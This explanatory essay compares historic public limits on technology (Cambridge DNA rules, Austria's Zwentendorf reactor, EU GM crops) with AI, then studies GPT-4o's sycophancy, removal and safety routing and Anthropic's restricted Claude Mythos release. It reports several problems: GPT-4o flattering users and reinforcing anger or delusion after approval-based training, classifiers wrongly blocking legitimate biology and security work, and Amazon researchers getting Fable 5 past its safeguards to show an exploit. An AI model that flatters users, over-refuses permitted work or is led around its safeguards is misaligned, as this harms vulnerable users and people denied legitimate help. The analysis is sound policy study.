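Most of the people involved now think the restriction was wise. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), the former councillor David Clem and the Biogen co-founder Phillip Sharp credit the settled rules with bringing in the biotech industry. Both profited from that industry, Clem as a developer of laboratory buildings. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who had wanted stronger rules, still calls the adopted ones a step forward for public health. No known public health crisis has come from recombinant DNA research, even in places with weaker rules, so the danger was probably smaller than people feared. The rules put only a small burden on Cambridge, which seems not to have needed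 the protection.

### Zwentendorf, the reactor that Austria never started

Austria's main parties, trade unions and employers all supported nuclear power in the 1960s. In 1968 a government led by the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) decided to build the country's first plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf on the Danube three years later under the Social Democrats (SPÖ). Local people raised few objections. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* cites figures from the early 1970s showing that more than half of the region's population favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent.

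A national opposition movement formed in the mid-1970s. The government assumed that people objected because they knew too little, so in 1976 it began holding public meetings with experts. Opponents filled the halls, challenged the experts in front of reporters and recruited more opponents.

By 1978 the plant was ready. The SPÖ chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had a majority in parliament but wanted the ÖVP to share responsibility for switching the reactor on. That summer the ÖVP's leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks. He said his party still favoured nuclear power in principle but put safety first, and that the safety questions remained open. Kreisky called a referendum, expecting to win. Shortly before the vote he hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote No even if they supported nuclear power.

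On 5 November, 1,606,308 people (50.47%) voted against starting the plant and 1,576,839 (49.53%) voted for it, according to *The year 1978*, a history on the plant's website. The gap was 29,469 votes, so Yes would have won if 14,735 No voters had switched. Opinion polls had predicted a comfortable Yes victory.

The margin was so small that almost anything could have tipped the result, and accounts differ over how the parties influenced it. The House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* stresses that Kreisky's hint prompted ÖVP members to campaign against the plant. Bayer puts more weight on people who stayed at home. The ÖVP told its supporters to follow their conscience, and turnout was low in many of its strongholds, which probably reduced the Yes vote. Pelinka's *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (1983) also describes the campaign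 as an indirect contest between government and opposition, though the employers and unions lost along with the government.

Party loyalty explains only part of the result. Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, voted 84% No, while Vienna voted 55% Yes. About 20,000 people had demonstrated in Vorarlberg a few years earlier against a reactor planned just across the Swiss border, and the main regional newspaper had opposed nuclear power throughout the decade. Bayer concludes that the movement forced the question onto the political agenda and that the parties then determined the outcome.

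Estimates of what Austria had spent on the plant vary widely. *Kreisky may quit over atom poll*, a news report from two days after the vote, gives $425 million, while Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* gives more than 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998), by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, describes "We can't waste all that money!" as the pro-nuclear side's best argument. It was a poor argument because the money was gone whichever way people voted. Austria's real loss was the electricity the plant would have produced, roughly 5 terawatt-hours a year if the 732-megawatt reactor had run 80% of the time, minus the costs of running it and dealing with the waste.

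The vote didn't settle the matter either. That December, Parliament unanimously passed a law against nuclear power, which kept the subject out of the next election. Kreisky stayed in office, and in May 1979 his party won its best result since the war. Many Austrians evidently rejected his reactor without wanting him out of office, as one would expect if the issue had low salience.

Opinion then swung back towards nuclear power. In March 1985 the SPÖ proposed a second referendum, but parliament backed it by only 91 votes to 90, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Thirteen months later the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and within days leading politicians from both big parties said the Zwentendorf project was over.

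Many Austrians now proudly remember 1978 as the moment when the nation turned against nuclear power. Bayer calls this memory largely a myth that politicians built after Chernobyl. The accident also made the decision look wiser than it did on the evidence available in 1978, even though the Soviet reactor's design was very different from Zwentendorf's. The decision was expensive, and Austria could have avoided most of the expense by voting before it built the plant.

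### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union approved nine genetically modified (GM) crop varieties between 1994 and 1998, according to *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system* by the Global Farmer Network, a group that supports the crops. In February 1997 Austria banned a GM maize that the EU had approved, and France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg followed with their own bans. New approvals then stopped.

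Applications for GMO approval in the EU stalled without any law ordering a halt, so the dates of the halt are uncertain. In its complaint, the United States dated it from October 1998, while CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal* gives June 1999 to August 2003. Approvals resumed in May 2004, after the EU introduced new rules on labelling GM food and tracing its ingredients.

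Retailers as well as governments restricted GM crops. At the end of the 1990s, several large supermarket chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand foods, and an approved crop is worth little to a food manufacturer if the big retailers won't stock products that contain it. Timing also hurt the crops. They reached Europe soon after the British government admitted in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, when public trust in official assurances about food was low.

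*GMO Trade Wars* (2005) explains that American regulators regarded GM organisms as "substantially equivalent" to conventional ones and imposed no special requirements for approval. The EU wanted a strict safety assessment of each new organism. American farmers then planted GM maize and soya on a very large scale.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. US industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, and it also ruled against the national bans. The ruling did not affect the labelling and traceability rules, as Greens/EFA's *No GMOs in our fields or on our tables* pointed out. The EU replied that the halt had already ended and that it had decided ten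 applications since the case began.

Our World Is Not For Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* reports that the complaining countries called the halt protectionism, while Greenpeace said that European consumers did not want the food and that the ruling would not lead to "a bushel more" of it being sold. Both motives could have contributed, because European farmers who didn't grow GM crops had nothing to lose from keeping out competitors who did. But protectionism is a poor explanation for why supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, because retailers gain nothing by shielding farmers from cheaper imports. Their decision is better evidence of what they thought shoppers wanted.

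People still disagree about whether the halt was justified. Exporters and seed companies lost sales because of it. Scientific reviews have since found no sign that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so the halt looks excessive as a health measure. Its defenders can answer that Europeans also wanted to know what they were eating and to be able to refuse GM food, and the labelling rules let them do both.

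### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some writers see Cambridge as a model for AI. MIT News quotes Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, who wrote in July 2026 that the city had found a "third path" between "reckless acceleration" and "fearful prohibition" by involving the public. Issues in Science and Technology similarly concludes that scientists' efforts to police themselves are never enough. It also describes how the lie detector escaped control. American judges began rejecting lie-detector evidence in the 1920s, but by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. Cases chosen because opposition succeeded show that it can work, but not how often.

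AI resembles the earlier technologies most in its need for physical sites. People can block a data centre, which needs land, power and usually a permit, just as they can block a laboratory, a reactor or a shipload of maize. But while Austria's vote against Zwentendorf kept the reactor from operating, a town that rejects a data centre still gets the chatbot, because the developer can run it from somewhere else. Rules on what companies may sell, like Europe's rules on GM food, apply wherever the product is made or run, and the EU's AI law works partly in this way.

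Frontier developers should be easier to supervise because there are few of them, much as Cambridge had only two universities to supervise at first. This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights.

Speed is a harder problem, because Cambridge took seven months to decide, and an AI company can release several new models in that time. A citizens' board judging one model might well finish its report after everyone had stopped using it. The board could do better by setting conditions for a whole class of systems, as the P1 to P4 levels did for experiments that nobody had yet designed.

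AI differs most clearly from all three cases in its military value. Politicians regularly oppose limits on AI because China might get ahead, whereas nobody argued that Austria would lose a war without Zwentendorf. Issues in Science and Technology describes a discouraging precedent from nuclear physics. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing findings on fission. When fewer papers appeared, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility and pressed Moscow harder to act. Voluntary restraint can also alarm the public. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that residents took the biologists' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt.

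Researchers and companies can also avoid local rules by working elsewhere. Gilbert went to Porton Down, and the Californian firm Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation in other places. Biogen's choice of Cambridge shows that access to talent can matter more than strict rules, and the same may be true of AI companies, which depend on scarce researchers, chips and electricity. Rules can also spread. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on recombinant DNA after Cambridge did.

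A developer's ability to move abroad matters more for some harms than for others. Europe kept GM food off its shelves while American farmers kept planting it, which was enough for shoppers who only wanted to avoid eating it. A similar restriction would also be enough for an AI product that mainly harms its users, but it would not protect Europeans from an AI system built in America that helped someone make a biological weapon or that its developers could no longer control.

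## GPT-4o: users against a developer's safety limits

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model could handle text, images and speech, and many people found it warm to talk to. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Some users fought OpenAI's changes to it for more than a year. They objected to safety limits and to ordinary product decisions, often together, though the two had different reasons and outcomes.

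| Date | Change | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Withdrawal of an over-agreeable update | Safety and quality | Permanent |
| 7 August 2025 | Removal of GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5 | Product decision | Reversed within days for paying users |
| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive conversations; parental controls | Safety limitation | Continued despite protest |
| 20 January 2026 | Age estimation | Safety limitation | Extended in August 2026 |
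| 13 February 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Product decision, on OpenAI's stated reasons | Permanent |

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a set of reward signals scores a model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

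Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

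So users' approval had helped to produce a model that was bad for some of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concluded that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, since no single default could suit the 500 million people who used it each week.

### Removal and return

When GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, explains this as a product decision to get rid of a confusing menu of models, which had left many people on the year-old default. OpenAI also had a safety worry about GPT-4o. The week before, it had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

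Users protested immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes crediting GPT-4o with helping the poster through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers cancelled. On 8 August Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. By 12 August every paying user had it back, while free users stayed with GPT-5. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists paid plans from $20 to $200 a month and reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

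In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied 1,482 English posts that protesters wrote on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers sorted the posts by hand. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote that losing the model without notice was a "huge blow" to their creative business.

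Lai also tested whether the lack of choice led users to move from private grief to demanding rights. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% used the language of rights, consent or fair process, against about 15% of the rest. But only 31 posts described the change that way, and calling a change "forced" is already close to making a complaint about rights. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so the study describes a small group of committed users and can't show what ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users thought.

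### Deaths, lawsuits and users in distress

On 26 August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in a Japanese register of corporate misconduct, summarises the main allegation, that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

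These are allegations, and a list of deaths can't show by itself that a chatbot caused any of them. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, we would expect about 70,000 suicides a year among 800 million people even if chatbots had no effect. The conversations are better evidence, because they show whether the chatbot steered a person towards help or away from it.

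In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of users (roughly 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% (560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The counts are based on 800 million weekly users, and some people probably belong to more than one group. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and count because they are so rare. The estimates also don't separate people whom ChatGPT harmed from people who were already in distress and may have found it helpful. With this many users in distress, even a small fault in how the model handles a crisis could affect a very large number of people.

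### How safety routing works

A week after the first suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced two measures that the company said it was already working on. One was a set of parental controls, released by the end of September. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress.

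The other measure applied to adults too. Software called a router monitors the conversation and, if it detects signs of acute distress, passes the user's message to a reasoning model, even if the user has selected a different model. Reasoning models take longer to answer and, in OpenAI's tests, follow safety guidelines more consistently. The reply appears in the same chat, and the next message may go back to the original model.

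In late September, users noticed that a model other than GPT-4o was answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the router, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress. A widow talking about her husband or a novelist writing a funeral scene might well trigger a switch.

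When the router switches someone who is not at risk, they lose a model they are paying to use, the voice changes in the middle of the conversation, and the answer may be slower. Such mistakes are bound to be common because few users are at risk. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are in danger, and that a router catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so nearly nine in ten of the people flagged would be in no danger. (These error rates are invented for illustration.) Routing could still be worthwhile, since a cautious reply does little harm and a bad reply to a suicidal person may do a great deal. The case for it is stronger if users can see the switch when it happens.

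### Telling adults from children

On 14 October 2025, 17 days after Turley's explanation, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company could now safely relax most of the restrictions, and that from December it would "treat adult users like adults", including by allowing erotica for those who had verified their age.

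To keep that promise, OpenAI needed to know who was an adult. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is usually active and changes in use over time. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may also use the general topics the user discusses. If the estimate is "under 18" or uncertain, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play.

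An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can appeal by sending a live selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the material within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This is a modest burden for most people, but some will reasonably object to showing their passport to write a violent short story. Some accounts can't use the verification process. A misjudged adult can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage restrictions and without advertisements.

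OpenAI's system also mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. With 100 million under-age users a week, that would be 12 million children. The Next Web (2026) puts the error rate at about 10%. Neither figure measures how often the system mistakes adults for children, though Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* mentions complaints from adults this happened to. If it happened to 1% of 700 million adults, that would be seven million people. Unless the system improves, OpenAI can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other.

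OpenAI put its erotic "adult mode" on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Its well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Employees and investors had also raised concerns. OpenAI therefore had financial reasons both to loosen limits and to keep them. Adult mode might have brought in revenue, but it could have cost OpenAI much more if it exposed children to sexual content.

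On 18 August 2026 the company went further and launched ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that the service automatically enrols everyone OpenAI detects as under 18, and that the chatbot doesn't use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that in October the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of the promised guardrails weren't working. If that is right, adults misjudged as under 18 face restrictions meant to protect teenagers, while many teenagers don't get that protection.

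### The argument over paternalism

Philosophers often distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means stepping in when a person may not be choosing freely or with full knowledge, for instance during a psychotic episode. Hard paternalism means overruling a competent adult for their own good. Routing someone in acute distress to a more careful model is easy to defend as soft paternalism. Routing everyone who brings up an emotional subject is much closer to hard paternalism, and many of the protesters objected to this.

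As well as companionship, some autistic users relied on GPT-4o for help organising their thoughts and feelings, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). People had spent months learning how to work with the model. OpenAI consulted a council of experts and more than 90 physicians on mental health, but it gave users no say before rerouting their conversations. Wu also cites a November 2025 post in which an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon.

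One objection to keeping GPT-4o is that a model trained partly on people's approval may make them fond of it whether or not it is good for them, so their fondness is weak evidence that it should stay. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers the attachment a safety concern in itself, because it can lead users to fight the model's removal. The paper's title rejects the protesters' common complaint that later models had lost their empathy. But the argument about fondness could be used to dismiss any satisfied customer, and it doesn't fit the people who missed GPT-4o because of their work. It needs evidence that the particular user is worse off, and nobody has that evidence for most users.

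Casey Fiesler, an academic cited by Willison, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice but noted that losing it overnight could also hurt someone who already relied on it. That is a safety reason to give users notice before removing a model, and OpenAI gave none in August.

Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. The result is the best available measure of how much of the protest concerned safety limits. Of the 27,560 posts containing a specific demand, 42% were for keeping or restoring access to GPT-4o, 46% were for OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions, and 21% were against interference with the model's behaviour, which includes routing and safety mechanisms. The percentages overlap because a post could contain several demands. Wu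 has not yet checked the sorting of demands against human judgement, so the 21% is rough, but it suggests that safety limits were a secondary grievance.

### Retirement, and how many people objected

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is short for "plenty of notice", although business and education customers could keep the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that its newer models now offered adjustable warmth. It gave no safety reason and didn't mention the lawsuits, but they may still have influenced the decision, since the legal risk would have continued while the model remained available.

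ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that January, according to LexisNexis, and 0.1% of them is 800,000 people. The number is lower if OpenAI meant daily users. Protesters replied that the percentage was misleading because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and paying users had to switch back to it by hand. They had a point, because if one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. But at least 95% of paying users would still have chosen something else on a typical day.

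Far fewer people protested than used the model. By 11 October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to 量子位, which is about 3% of 800,000 and 0.003% of all weekly users. A petition for OpenAI to publish the model's weights had 472. About thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco office on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. Most disappointed customers never sign a petition, so signatures undercount them, but these numbers are weak evidence of a mass revolt.

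The campaign continued with smaller demands. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. It argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. None of those ratings covers emotional dependence, the subject of the lawsuits, and anyone running published weights could leave out the safety routing. Keeping the weights is a much easier request to grant. Anthropic, a rival developer, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for the company's lifetime. OpenAI had not answered the campaigners by October. Outside software can still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but only until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January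 14* (2026).

Meanwhile, public officials were pushing for tighter limits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight American states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry. OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits.

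### What paying customers could change

The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows that paying customers can reverse a product decision within days. OpenAI hadn't removed the model for safety reasons, so the episode doesn't show that customers can reverse a safety limit. The return still had a safety downside, because it gave a model that OpenAI knew was poor at spotting emotional dependency back to the people most attached to it. OpenAI then kept GPT-4o available but routed the conversations that worried it most to a different model.

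Customers had less power over routing, partly because leaving would not have given them what they wanted. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (taking one's business elsewhere) and voice (staying to complain). Users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend could cancel their subscriptions, but they would then lose the friend, which ran only on OpenAI's models. The threat of cancellations was also small by February 2026. If all 800,000 remaining users had been on the $20 plan and had left together, OpenAI would have lost about $16 million a month, and it had to weigh that against the risk of action by courts and regulators.

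Complaints did affect how the limits felt. OpenAI credits users' feedback for the warmer tone of later models, and in the same post that retired GPT-4o it promised fewer "unnecessary refusals" and less preaching. Altman's October promise was a bigger concession, at least on paper, and he made it while OpenAI was still testing the new router. Lawsuits put pressure on OpenAI to keep the limits that survived, and only a small group of customers opposed them. A limit would be much harder to keep if it annoyed a tenth of subscribers and addressed a danger that hadn't yet reached a court.

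## Claude Mythos: withholding a powerful model from general release

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 before anyone had reported harm from it, whereas OpenAI announced safety routing for ChatGPT a week after bereaved parents sued the company. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally, so it gave access only to about 50 organisations that could use the model to repair their systems. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Three days after that, a US government order led the company to switch that model off for everyone.

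### What Anthropic tested, and who got access

All large programs contain bugs, and some bugs let an intruder steal data or take over a machine. Finding the serious ones used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to search widely used software. The model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

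Anthropic described only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text containing the details. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had those details in April.

Anthropic tried to give defenders time to patch software flaws before attackers could exploit them. It gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code, and agreed to share what they learned where possible. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per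 million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

No law required Anthropic to withhold the model from general release. In the model's system card, a long report on its tests, the company attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it applies to dangerous models, had not required it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a system card without selling the model.

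Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had better grounds for restricting the model than OpenAI had for delaying GPT-2 in 2019. He reasoned that OpenAI hadn't known what its model might do, while Anthropic expected a flood of new ways to attack nearly all the world's software.

Despite the restriction, a few members of a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it, Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

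### From 50 organisations to the public

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations receive Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, with safeguards; existing partners get Claude Mythos 5, with fewer |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models after a US government directive |
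| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, without prompting it directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

Anthropic's account of its readiness changed in a week. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said that general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June the company called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Perhaps it finished them that week. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, and ITPro reports that it had tried cyber safeguards on a weaker model, Opus 4.7. But the difference between the two statements is hard to explain,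 and Anthropic did not offer an explanation.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic explained at launch that they differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens with suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

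The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them, but the effect depends on the user's field. Someone drafting contracts would almost never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would find that Fable 5 did not answer most questions about biology.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test.

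### What the government wanted

The Trump administration changed its position on who should have the model several times in three months. In late April, officials told Anthropic they opposed its plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). They reportedly feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

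The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of its models. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that label and use Mythos.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had pulled an earlier version, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026). The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access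 to such a model and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Those 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the wait before a public release could be longer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the requested period was up to 90 days in the first draft. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

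Ten days later the government used export controls to stop a release anyway. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all customers. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

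The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier made the product more annoying for programmers and added very little safety. The government has not given a comparably detailed account.

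The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models, and their safeguards, when those models advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Fortune (2026) described this as something of a reset in a turbulent relationship.

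### Excluded, blocked and unconvinced

Anthropic's launch partners were American companies and organisations, though attackers can target software anywhere. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that it included Samsung and NATO. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the 200 partners were only 0.1% of that total.

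Anthropic later widened access by controlling what users receive. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company reasons that a customer who gets only a list of flaws and suggested patches has little chance of steering the model towards an attack. This helps a hospital that wants its code checked, but not a researcher who needs to work with the model directly. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Its head of product for research, Dianne Penn, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the safeguards would catch some legitimate scientific and security work. Security professionals outside the partner organisations had to wait until October, six months after the first announcement, for a general way to apply.

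Critics also attacked the release from opposite sides, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*. One view is that classifiers only delay misuse, and that a model with these abilities perhaps shouldn't be public at all. The other is that Anthropic spent two months advertising the model as dangerous and then sold it to any paying customer.

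The cynical view has some merit. The warning brought Anthropic enormous publicity, and the company may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April anyway. In June it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then bring it back when capacity allowed. This doesn't contradict its earlier reply to the White House, since serving 70 more organisations takes far less computing power than serving the public. But publicity doesn't explain the flaws that developers later patched, and an administration that had been fighting Anthropic had no reason to help it exaggerate the danger. The product on sale in June also lacked the abilities Anthropic had warned about, as long as its classifiers held, and by the end of the month nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it.

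### Open weights, and how long a limit lasts

All of these safeguards depend on Anthropic controlling access to the model, which lets it place classifiers between the user and the model, keep records and close accounts. If Anthropic had published the weights, it would have lost that control, and the June directive could not have cut off access to the model.

The best argument for publishing a model's weights is that users can keep running the model if their access is cut off. Customers around the world lost a product overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, which Anthropic thought was a misunderstanding. A bank running published weights on its own machines would have kept its model, and would not have to let a supplier hold its confidential code for 30 days. In a 2025 essay, Altman favoured more open-sourcing for a related reason, as protection against concentrated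 state power.

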